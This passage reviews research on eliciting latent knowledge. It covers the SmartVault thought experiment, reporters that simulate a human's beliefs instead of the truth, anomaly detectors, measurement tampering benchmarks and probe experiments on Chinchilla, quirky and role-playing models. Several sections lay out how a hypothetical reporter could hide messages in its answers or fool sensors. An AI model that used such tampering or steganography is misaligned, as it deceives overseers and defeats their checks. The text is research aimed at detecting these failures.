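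Their answer was to use an intermediate model. If the person's model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might find most of the person's errors with a tiny fraction of the compute. One objection is that a model so close to the person's in size would lack most of the predictor's knowledge, including knowledge of the subtlest methods of tampering. The reply is that it only has to find the errors large enough to produce a correlation the person would notice, and a slightly better model may find those first. Which is right depends on how knowledge is distributed between small and large models, which the sketch doesn't establish.

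Christiano and colleagues thought there could well be a check that would take a lot of computation to cheat, though they didn't know how to construct one. If training chooses sets of scenes at random, a simulator can't predict which other scenes its answers must fit, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially. Answering honestly might then take the least computation.

### Why the answers fit together

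Another option is to trace why a reporter's answers are consistent, as Christiano and colleagues hoped to do. People expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. Running the whole system on thousands of scenes would confirm that a reporter's answers match this expectation. But suppose the predictor has one neuron for the diamond's presence at minute 10 and another for minute 11, with a large weight between them. If the reporter reads these neurons, the weight explains its consistency much more briefly than the thousands of runs do. The explanation for a human simulator would be longer, because it would have to derive patterns in the footage from the predictor and then show that the person's inferences from those patterns are consistent.

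Christiano and colleagues suggested several ways to use this. Training could favour reporters with short explanations, or those whose explanations rest on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter. It could also treat the explanation as evidence. Suppose the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the predictor's variables with the person's has a prior probability of one in a million. We should start to believe it once we find an explanation more than a million times as likely under that hypothesis as for a random reporter. A simulator's consistency would be weak evidence, because the simulator's search for a consistent story already explains it.

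A later version, described in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, doesn't use the reporter's answers. It first uses scenes without tampering to find the normal reason why the diamond looks safe, then tests whether that reason still applies to a new scene. If the diamond appears on camera for some other reason, the system raises an alarm. The system doesn't need to represent what anyone would believe.

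This assumes that an efficient test can tell the normal reason from the abnormal one. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* questions that assumption with an analogy from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n divides aⁿ − a for various values of a. Every prime passes, but so do a few composites called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If an AI searches for a number that passes the test and has a property that is rare in primes but common in composites, it may return a Carmichael number. A search for plans that make the diamond look safe could likewise return one that tampers. Mathematicians have stronger primality tests, but there might be no learnable test that does the same for tampering.

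Anomaly detectors work on some easier problems. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. On language models it reaches an AUROC above 0.98, meaning it scores a random anomalous example above a random normal one more than 98% of the time. A planted trigger is a much more definite departure from normal processing than a person's honest mistake about a diamond, so this result is little evidence about whether a detector would notice the mistake.

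### Three proposals from the ELK prize

The competition drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes. Many entries were meant to reward something the direct translator does and the human simulator doesn't. The counterexamples share the assumption that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating.

In the two worlds with identical footage, the simulator gives the same answer and the translator doesn't, so training could reward a reporter whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. However, a simulator can use that state as a source of random numbers. If the footage leaves a person 97% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter answers "No" on 3% of such scenes and uses the activations to choose which. Its answers now differ between scenes with identical footage, but the differences are unrelated to whether the diamond was stolen.

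A reward for *useful* variation is harder to cheat. Many entrants proposed training a second AI to do some task with the reporter's answers, most often guessing the predictor's activations, and rewarding the reporter when its answers helped. Random-looking answers would be little use to an AI with limited computing power. But the reporter could hide a message in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions where the person has no opinion. Suppose there are 20 such questions and the true answer to each has a 90% chance of being "No". Honest answers carry about 9.4 bits of information, while freely chosen ones can carry 20, so a hidden message can be more useful to the second AI than the truth.

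Entrants responded by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring answers to different questions to be consistent. The reporter would then have to hide its message in its choice of a whole possible world that a person would find believable. It could encode the message in details of the far side of the moon, for example, since nothing in the vault depends on them. Leaving out irrelevant questions would prevent that, but where tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves open whether it has occurred, so the reporter could use that answer to carry part of the message. It isn't clear that a reporter could do this efficiently, and the organisers considered the assumption that it could pessimistic enough to award prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

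A third group of proposals would penalise a reporter whose internal workings help to predict people. A test could check whether the reporter's activations help to predict a person's answers to questions she is unsure about, or her estimates of her own uncertainty. A simulator could pass such a test if it were scrambled so that it still gave the person's answers but its internal workings were useless for anything else. Cryptographers consider such strong scrambling plausible, and much weaker scrambling would defeat the actual proposals. Even without scrambling, the penalty might also fall on a direct translator, because people are right about most things and the truth it contains is therefore a good predictor of what they believe.

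Several entrants proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agree with one another. This is cross-view agreement applied to reporters instead of wordings, and it has the same weakness. If training tends to produce reporters that simulate the same person, those reporters will agree with one another too.

### Adding sensors

Installing a microphone in the vault can change what a person believes without moving the diamond. Developers could train the predictor to predict only the camera, while the person who labels the scenes also sees readings from other sensors. A simulator of somebody who watches only the camera would then get some labels wrong. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that a better simulator would still match the labels by predicting the readings of all the sensors and reporting what a person would conclude from them. This simulator needn't take much more computation,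 and the AI could infer that hidden sensors exist from information about its developers' habits.

Developers could go further and train a model to predict any sensor's reading from its description, then ask it about sensors that nobody has built. But every description in its training data would be of a real sensor. If the model could tell that a described sensor did not exist, it might treat the description as a sign of something odd in the dataset and predict accordingly. Perhaps no sensor would help if the AI had also filled the vault with tiny machines that imitated the result of any measurement.

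Experiments after the fact have a related problem. We could regard a vault as suspicious if a short sequence of actions would reveal something wrong with its sensors. But an AI might also produce the same apparent revelation in an honest vault by tampering with it from scratch. Suppose that takes 200 steps, and that an AI which spends 10N + 100 steps on its original tampering can undo it in N steps. If the original tampering took 200 steps, undoing it takes 10, far fewer than the 200 needed to fake a revelation in an honest vault. If it took 3,100 steps, undoing it takes 300, so the tampered vault looks less suspicious than an honest one.

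*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests what several sensors can contribute in practice. It introduces four text datasets, each with a trusted part, where the measurements match the facts, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. The task is to tell, when every measurement is positive, whether the desired outcome happened (a real positive) or didn't (a fake positive). The detection methods may use the measurements but not the true outcomes.

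One dataset is a Python version of the SmartVault. A vault object starts with a diamond in it, and then short pieces of code for a protector and a robber act on the vault. The measurements are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector's code replaces the functions that report the shine and the description, and then the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives.

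The method that makes the most use of several sensors relies on failed tampering. When a robber fools two measurements but not the third, the measurements conflict. A probe is trained to distinguish these conflicts from trusted examples, in the hope that it will score fake positives as more like conflicts than real positives are. Another method removes the direction in the activations that predicts whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on what remains of the trusted examples' activations.

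On the Python vault, four methods beat simple baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true outcomes. A second dataset, which is closer to the contrast between truth and belief, consists of stories about an AI that must earn a set profit. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. The true outcome is GPT-4's answer to whether the money is really in the account. The probe for conflicts did best, but still much worse than a probe trained on the true outcomes, which was nearly perfect. A probe trained only on the trusted stories had an AUROC significantly *below* 0.5, so it tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On a dataset of computer programs and their tests, none of the methods came much closer to the performance of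 a probe trained on true outcomes.

These results are evidence that conflicts between sensors can help find cases where all the sensors are wrong. But they depend on thieves sometimes failing, because a thief who always fooled every sensor or none would leave no conflicts to learn from. Roger and colleagues considered two of their datasets much less realistic because failed tampering left no strong evidence in them.

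### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

Developers can also change the evaluator instead of the evidence. The Alignment Research Center considered training on the judgments of a sequence of overseers, H(1) to H(N), each more careful than the last, hoping that the model would extrapolate to the truth. Any fact on which two overseers disagree rules out a reporter that always simulates the less careful one. But a reporter that always simulated a still more careful overseer, H(M) with M larger than N, might survive and still miss certain kinds of tampering. If every label came with its overseer's number, the reporter would have to reproduce each overseer's mistakes, so it couldn't always simulate H(M). It could instead learn how the labels were produced, and nobody knows what it would do when given a number it hadn't seen in training.

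*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries a version of this with verbal descriptions. Harris and colleagues label each training example with a description of the evaluator behind the feedback, then give the trained model a description of a better evaluator than any in training. They compare this with training on the same data without labels, and with shuffled labels to control for the extra text.

In the first experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained on labeled political articles written from progressive or conservative perspectives, then told that the evaluator was unbiased. An automated grader judged 64.8% of its paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop.

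The second experiment used questions with a factual answer. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, which was wrong half the time, and had to say whether the user was correct. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the label. When the label gave a suggestibility of 0%, which never occurred in training, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. These appear to be shares of all the questions, so 50% would mean accepting every wrong answer. The improvement was uneven, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points over nine runs, because three runs kept the original model's tendency to agree.

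The rewards make this case easier than the vault. Since s was spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, it averaged 1, and a model that ignored the label earned as much reward on average by accepting a wrong answer as by rejecting it. With correct labels, the model could learn that rejecting wrong answers earned more reward whenever s was below 1, as it was in about half of its training examples. Moving to a suggestibility of 0% continued a pattern in which the rewards already favored the truth when labels were stricter. In the vault, no evaluator in the training data would have rewarded the true answer about the diamond, however strict the label.

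Harris and colleagues present the method as an improvement but not a solution to ELK, and they discuss two objections. The first is that a label may describe the feedback inaccurately, but they think it is easier to describe how one gives feedback than to give the feedback one really wants. They are less sure about the second, that a model might use the label only to identify which of its actual evaluators was involved. If the label described an evaluator who could see everything in the vault, such a model might infer that no such evaluator exists and keep predicting what the real ones would say.

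## Experiments in which an opinion competes with the truth

Researchers can create a conflict like the imaginary SmartVault's in real models by putting a wrong opinion into the text or training a model to give wrong answers. They then check whether a probe's output matches the truth or the wrong opinion or answer. Farquhar and colleagues did this in 2023 to find out what CCS learns in practice, because their theorems only establish what its loss permits it to learn.

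### Banana or shed

The experiments used three models, all from 2022 or earlier. T5-11B was one of the models in the CCS paper, T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it further trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, was trained only to predict text. The main questions came from three datasets in the CCS paper: film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDb), yes-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and short texts to match with one of two topics (DBpedia).

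The researchers compared CCS with two label-free methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Burns and colleagues had tried as an alternative to CCS, uses the main direction of variation in the differences between paired activations. K-means sorts these differences into two clusters. The researchers ran each method with 50 random seeds, so in each setting CCS produced 50 probes that differed only in their starting weights. They reported the results for every seed, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the seed with the lowest loss.

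In the first experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". On Chinchilla, all three methods (CCS, PCA and k-means) had classified the original film reviews well, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means separated the prompts by their last word instead. Many CCS probes did this perfectly, while others did much less well.

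The effect varied with the model and the dataset. On DBpedia, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the correct topic than with the added word, and PCA and k-means still found the topic. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added words, although some of its CCS probes detected them too.

A critic objected that a probe for "Banana" should do badly on the CCS loss. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word, so such a probe would give 1 to both halves of a Banana pair and 0 to both halves of a Shed pair. The consistency term would be [1 − (1 − 1)]² = 1 for the first and [0 − (1 − 0)]² = 1 for the second, which is the worst possible value. The research team answered that the CCS probes respond to a *combination* of the added word and the label:

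| Added word | Output for the "positive" half | Output for the "negative" half | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is the zero-loss probe from Theorem 1, with h recording the added word.

A linear probe can learn this only if the activations contain a direction for the combination. CCS's normalisation subtracts the average of the "positive" group and the average of the "negative" group from their respective members. This does not remove the direction, because the added words are random and so the combination is present in half of each group.

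The team said that some plots left out of the paper showed such a direction. It also suggested that a model might have one because, when a text makes a statement and then answers "Yes" or "No", whether the answer is right depends on this kind of combination. The critic found it hard to believe that models have such directions for arbitrary pairs of features, and the team called the general claim speculation.

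Stronger normalisation wouldn't help, because when CCS works as intended it relies on a similar combination, of the label and the review's sentiment.

### What Alice thinks

A stray "Banana" is unlikely in a real dataset, so the next experiment used an opinion. In the prompt, Alice was an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by a statement, chosen at random, that Alice thought it was positive or that she thought it was negative, and then by the question "What do you think?" One half of the contrast pair ended with the answer that the review was positive, and the other with the answer that it was negative.

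On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS probes no longer split into two groups. The problem appeared at every layer of Chinchilla the researchers tried. One mention of Alice's view was enough to cause it in Chinchilla and T5-11B. In T5-FLAN-XXL it took about five mentions, and even then the CCS probes were split.

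Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probes may not track Alice's belief at all, although they appear to follow it rather than the truth. A feature that records whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt would produce the same results. The prompt also strongly implies that the speaker will agree with Alice, so a probe for likely text would match her opinion too.

A third experiment removed the matching words by never stating Alice's view of the test question. Chinchilla read three worked examples from DBpedia and then had to classify a new text. In the examples, Alice chose the correct topic unless it was "company", a word she avoided because she was an anti-capitalist. She said, for instance, that a text about a large drinks company was about an album. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which of a probe's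 two groups counted as "true", because including the company texts could have led them to reverse the labels of a probe that followed Alice.

Almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's answer on the company texts instead of the correct one. CCS performed fairly well on the other topics, so this was not a general failure. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic on company texts as well, although the activations also visibly grouped into company and non-company texts.

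This is better evidence that a probe can pick up a character's verdicts when the text doesn't spell them out, but it is still weak evidence about belief. Alice knows that the drinks company is a company but avoids saying so. The contrast pairs also ended by reporting her answer, for example that Alice says "Choice 1". If she would say "Choice 1", that sentence is true whatever the text is about, so a probe that tracked the truth of the whole sentence would also seem to follow Alice.

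The result did not hold for the other two models. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate on both kinds of text, and T5-11B's seemed mainly to detect whether a text was about a company. The team also looked for CCS probes that tracked mistaken beliefs associated with a political position, and mostly found probes that were inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the team still thought their hypothesis about other agents' beliefs was 90–95% likely to be correct, but they were less confident than before.

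### Changing the prompt without adding an opinion

The researchers also tested ordinary variations in the prompt on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. A second prompt added instructions to read the question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. A third attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith.

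On Chinchilla, both sets of instructions made the label-free methods more accurate, especially PCA and k-means. The instructions also helped without the professor, so he can't be the whole explanation. The other two models showed less systematic differences, and T5-11B mostly stayed at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argued that if a method were detecting the model's knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't matter, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the right prompt. Perhaps the prompt determines whether a probe finds a typical writer's verdict or a careful writer's. Or the instructions may simply have made the task clearer.

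They then compared the verdicts of CCS and PCA. If two methods were each 80% accurate and made independent errors, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. In every case the researchers checked, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict. This suggests that the consistency term contributed little to what CCS found.

One objection to all these results is that Chinchilla was the wrong model to study, because it only predicts human text and so might contain nothing except simulations of human writers. The team accepted that not studying models trained to act as agents was a significant limitation, but expected those models to contain simulated beliefs too.

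Another reader replied with a story in which some children think there are cookies in the kitchen, but their father has eaten them. To predict what the children will find, a model has to represent the facts separately from what the children believe. This is a good reason to expect even a text predictor to have some feature for truth. But the writer of the story knows where the cookies went, so the example doesn't separate the truth from the writer's belief.

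### Training a model to make Bob's mistakes

In the same month, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark that trains mistakes into the model, whereas a prompt can only suggest an opinion. Its 12 datasets come with 96 "quirky" models, which the researchers fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions Alice (not the film critic) and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. For example, if Bob added 1 to the first digit of every sum, the model would learn to accept 23 + 45 = 68 for Alice and 78 for Bob.

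The most demanding test trains a probe on correctly labeled easy questions in Alice's name, then evaluates it on hard questions in Bob's name. This resembles ARC's division between easy scenes that people can label and hard ones that they can't. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's answer would do well in training but repeat Bob's errors in the test.

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. For example, if a model's output had an AUROC of 0.95 for Alice and 0.35 for Bob, recovering 75% of the gap would mean that the probe scored 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.80 on Bob's questions. This method uses labels, and it did better than CCS, which the researchers also tested. Probes usually worked best in the middle layers. An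 anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried adding paraphrase invariance on the same benchmark.

These results are encouraging because the probe mostly recovered the right answers to Bob's questions without labels for them. They show that a model can keep computing an answer after being trained to output a different one.

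But Bob's rule is only a stand-in for a prediction of human belief. The models had already learned arithmetic, facts and language when fine-tuning added the rule, which a single name switches on. A model would learn to predict what people believe from the same text that gave it its knowledge, and it would use that prediction constantly. The prediction might be much harder to separate from the truth than a late addition like Bob's rule.

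Bob's opinions also don't have to be consistent with each other. Under the illustrative rule, he thinks that 23 + 45 = 78 and that 45 + 33 = 88, both of which are ten too high. If he also knows that 68 − 45 = 23, his opinions about addition and subtraction conflict. The vault's onlooker is wrong about the diamond, but her mistake fits everything else she believes, so a consistency check that caught Bob's errors could still miss hers.

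The probe may not have found the model's own belief either. Fine-tuning taught the model to produce Alice's answers, so it might compute what Alice would say even when the prompt mentions Bob. Because Alice is always right, a probe for her answers would get the same score as a probe for the truth.

### Speaking as Darwin

Models have already learned a good deal about what people used to believe, which gives researchers a more natural kind of mistaken opinion to study. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were generic figures, such as an Athenian chronicler. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

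For each character, they had another model write 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a luminiferous aether. All 240 statements are false, so any difference between the two sets depends on the character. The researchers then trained truth probes on 1,600 labeled statements, half true and half false.

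They induced the characters in four ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the character. Two others were adding up to 32 biographical questions and answers to the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on 300 answers written in character. The most intensive was Open Character Training, which trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

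For comparison, the experiment included models with emergent misalignment, meaning that training on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice, had made them misbehave much more widely. The table shows how far the scores of false statements moved on a scale where 0 is the average probe score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. It also shows how often the model defended a false claim after a user challenged it.

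| Training | Movement towards "true", Llama | Movement towards "true", Qwen | Claims defended, Llama | Claims defended, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% | 17% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 or 0.20, depending on the layer | 0.09 | 62% | 42% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 43% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The Open Character Training figures measure movement relative to the statements the character would have rejected, and the probe results for emergent misalignment come from different statements, which deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible. Still, ordinary fine-tuning clearly changed what the model said far more than it changed the truth probe's readings. The fine-tuned Llama took on the character's identity in 98% of its answers to questions about details such as its name and birthplace,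 but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged. Prompting also changed the probe's readings very little.

Open Character Training seems to have had a deeper effect on the models. The trained Llama models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Probe scores were also modestly related to behaviour on individual statements, at least in the models fine-tuned on a character's answers. These models defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

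The result that bears most directly on the human simulator comes from a second kind of probe, which Sturgeon and colleagues trained to distinguish the falsehoods a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine of −0.003, so the two were no more alike than two random directions.

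This supports part of Farquhar and colleagues' conjecture, that models represent other people's beliefs in a form a linear probe can read. It also suggests that a probe with good labels can distinguish those beliefs from the truth. When the researchers removed the endorsement direction from the activations, 61% of the effect of Open Character Training remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen, which suggests that the effect was not just the truth probe picking up what the character would endorse.

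However, the right angle follows partly from the design. The second probe was trained only on false statements, so it learned to distinguish those Darwin believed from those he rejected. Darwin also believed many true things, so a probe for everything he believed would have to accept those too, and its outputs would be strongly correlated with the truth. The experiment doesn't show that this fuller belief probe would be at right angles to the truth probe, or that a search without labels would be more likely to find one than the other.

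The endorsement probe might also have picked up something other than belief. The instructions for the two sets differed, and the statements a character would have rejected could include made-up historical events, so the sets may have differed in style or plausibility. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly cautioned that their truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

The labels for the truth probes came from modern knowledge. When the model plays Darwin, the probes can show that its internal judgment about the aether is closer to a modern physicist's than to Darwin's, but not whether that judgment is the model's own belief or its prediction of what a modern physicist would say, because the two agree about the aether.

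### A verdict already present in the output

In the role-play study, the model's answers differed from the probe's readings because the model was playing a character, but a more ordinary fault can also produce such a gap. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and a proposed conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid.

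The model answered "YES" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe trained on its labelled activations had an AUROC of 0.96 on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. From these two figures alone, one would conclude that the model's activations encoded most of the correct answers and its output concealed them.

The researchers then took the scores that the model assigns to possible next words before it chooses one, and subtracted the score for "NO" from the score for "YES". This margin was always positive, so the model always chose "YES", but the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Without any probe, it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.89. Most of the verdict on validity had therefore reached the output, and the model was only using the wrong cut-off.

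Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Since half of the conclusions were valid, the researchers could place the cut-off without labels, at the median margin. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because the examples also shifted the margins. The probe's advantage over the margin fell with model size, from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion.

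Researchers should therefore compare a probe with the margin before they conclude that the probe has found hidden knowledge. Burns and colleagues did correct for a model's bias towards particular answers when they compared CCS with direct questioning, so a bad cut-off is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Nor can it explain the results with Bob, because they are measured by AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers and not on the cut-off.

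Probes can also pick up cues that have little to do with the verdict. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, which made it impossible to tell whether a conclusion followed, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.82. The probe presumably picked up how plausible each conclusion sounded. In another test, models wrote the conclusions themselves. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for probes.

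To exclude such cues, the researchers built a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge whether a statement of the ant's final position is true. Every wrong position was the correct position for some other path, so the position alone didn't reveal whether the statement was true. On paths of two or three steps, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59. On longer paths, they scored 0.58 and 0.54, close to chance. The model seems not to have tracked the ant on those paths, which left the probe little to detect.

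The tasks were artificial, no model had more than 8 billion parameters, and no task included a mistaken person whose belief a probe might have found instead of the truth. The results are still useful for judging the other experiments, because a difference between a probe and a model's answer may come from a bias towards "YES" rather than a conflict between truth and opinion.

### Questions without an answer key

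Every experiment here needed an answer key that somebody was able to write. So in each experiment, at least one person's verdicts match the entire key, even if another person's do not.

| Experiment | Verdicts that differ from the key | Verdicts that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with an opinion added | Alice's | Those of a person who reads the reviews |
| Quirky models | Bob's | Alice's |
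| Role-play | Those of Darwin and his contemporaries | Those of a well-informed person today |
| Logic problems and the ant | The model's stated answers | Those of a person who works carefully through each problem |

A probe that predicted the verdicts in the last column would get the same score as a probe for the truth. None of these experiments tests the case ELK was meant for, in which the model can answer a question but no person can. The Quirky Models benchmark leaves out subjects where even experts struggle, because researchers couldn't score the probes without reliable answers.

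Researchers could test probes on questions that nobody could answer when a model was trained, but that an experiment later settled, contrary to what experts had confidently expected. A probe for expert belief would fail on these questions, while a probe for the truth could succeed if the model had inferred the answers from its training data. But if every probe failed, researchers would still need to find out whether the model had inferred the answers at all.

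## Experiments that add paraphrase and coherence requirements

Requiring a probe to give consistent answers across more versions of a statement could reduce noise by ruling out features that depend on wording. According to the symmetry argument, however, this requirement can't separate truth from predicted human belief if every version preserves both. Reducing noise can raise accuracy on its own, so higher accuracy doesn't show that a method has separated the two.

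### VINC-S

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make CCS more robust by adding paraphrases. Their method, VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision), looks for one direction w in a model's activations and scores a statement by how far its activations lie along w. The team later published the experiment and described it as largely unsuccessful.

They started from PCA on contrast pairs, which had done almost as well as CCS although its objective doesn't mention logic. EleutherAI showed that it contains a negation requirement anyway. If A is the score of a statement and B the score of its negation, PCA maximises the variance of A − B, and

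Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The last term is largest when A and B move in opposite directions, as a consistent person's confidence in a statement and its negation would. VINC-S weights this term separately from the variances and adds two more, which gives four terms:

- **Variance** rewards a direction if the average score of a group of paraphrases differs a lot from one group to another.
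- **Paraphrase invariance** penalises differences in score within a group.
- **Negation consistency** rewards opposite movement between a group and its negations.
- **Supervision** uses any available labels, and rewards a large gap between the average true statement and the average false one.

We can write each term as wᵀMw, where M is a square matrix calculated from the activations. The weighted sum of the terms is then wᵀAw, where A is the weighted sum of the four matrices. VINC-S fixes the length of w at 1, since otherwise a longer w would get a higher total without pointing in a better direction. To find the maximum, we set the derivative of wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero, which gives

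Aw = λw.

So w must be an eigenvector of A, a direction that A stretches by a factor λ without turning it. The total for that direction is wᵀAw = λwᵀw = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest λ. Unlike CCS, the method has an exact solution and doesn't depend on a random starting point. It doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so EleutherAI used labels to decide.

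A made-up example shows what the paraphrase term can and can't do. Suppose the activations have three perpendicular directions. One records the truth as +1 or −1, another records a person's verdict as +1.5 or −1.5, and the third records a quirk of wording. Half of the statements are true, and the person believes half of them and is right about three-quarters. With no labels, a weight of 1 on variance and on negation consistency, and a weight of β on paraphrase invariance, A might be:

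| | Truth | Belief | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Belief | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Wording | 0 | 0 | 12 − 6β |

If β is 0, the largest eigenvalue is 12 and the method picks the quirk of wording. If β is 1, the quirk's eigenvalue falls to 6, and the largest is about 10.4, for a direction that combines truth and belief with weights in the ratio 1 to 2.1. On the question of the stolen diamond, truth contributes −1 and belief contributes 2.1 × 1.5 ≈ 3.2, so the probe indicates that the diamond is there. The paraphrase term keeps the quirk out of the chosen direction, but it doesn't affect the entries for truth and belief, because neither varies between paraphrases. Belief determines the probe's output only because its activations are larger, and truth would determine it if we swapped the sizes.

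EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models benchmark, training probes on easy questions in truthful Alice's name and testing them on harder questions in error-prone Bob's. These are the AUROCs averaged over all layers:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VINC-S with the best weights | 0.648 |
| Supervision only (difference in means) | 0.63 |
| Variance and negation consistency in equal parts (PCA on contrast pairs) | 0.611 |

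The best weights rank about 37 more pairs of true and false statements correctly per thousand than PCA does. EleutherAI called all the effects small and concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and that negation consistency was harmful across layers. All the settings that included variance and left out negation consistency scored 0.648, so the amount of paraphrase invariance apparently mattered little among them. The team had expected variance to be useless, because there is no principled reason why truth should vary most, but it was important.

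The team also looked at each model's earliest informative layer, roughly the first where a probe comes close to its best performance on familiar data. Almost any weights worked at that layer as long as variance had its full weight. One limitation is that the probes used activations at the answer word, a position that the models' fine-tuning had not covered.

This is weak evidence that paraphrases reduce noise, and even a large gain would not have shown that they separate truth from belief. The probes trained only on questions in Alice's name, and rewording those questions changed neither the truth nor her verdict. Replacing "Alice" with "Bob" would have changed the verdict without changing the truth.

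### Rephrased inputs at OpenAI

EleutherAI cites an earlier negative result from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's faulty labels. The weak model stands in for people supervising a model more capable than they are. For each of 22 language datasets, the researchers trained a small model from the GPT-4 family on half the data with correct labels, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger model from the same family on those labels.

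In a side experiment, the larger model rephrased each input, and an extra loss penalised it for predicting different labels for the original and the rephrased version. The researchers found no improvement on the datasets they selected for this test. They reported this in a few lines, without figures, among preliminary experiments that they had not fully tuned. The result concerns 2023 models and is weak evidence even on whether paraphrases reduce noise.

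The evidence is weaker still on separating truth from predicted human belief. The large model could have imitated the small model's errors instead of learning the truth, but it had never learned to predict those errors before fine-tuning. Larger students also agreed less with their supervisors. The paper warns that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so imitation may be a bigger problem for them than it was in these experiments. EleutherAI counted the result as some evidence against paraphrase invariance, but thought the reasons for expecting the invariance to help were more likely to hold for more capable models.

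### Does one direction cover different kinds of statement?

VINC-S and CCS both assume that a model uses the same direction for a statement and its negation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this assumption on eight Llama models, using labelled statements on six topics, including cities, inventors and the symbols of chemical elements. For each topic, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations.

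| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with or without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with or without chat or instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

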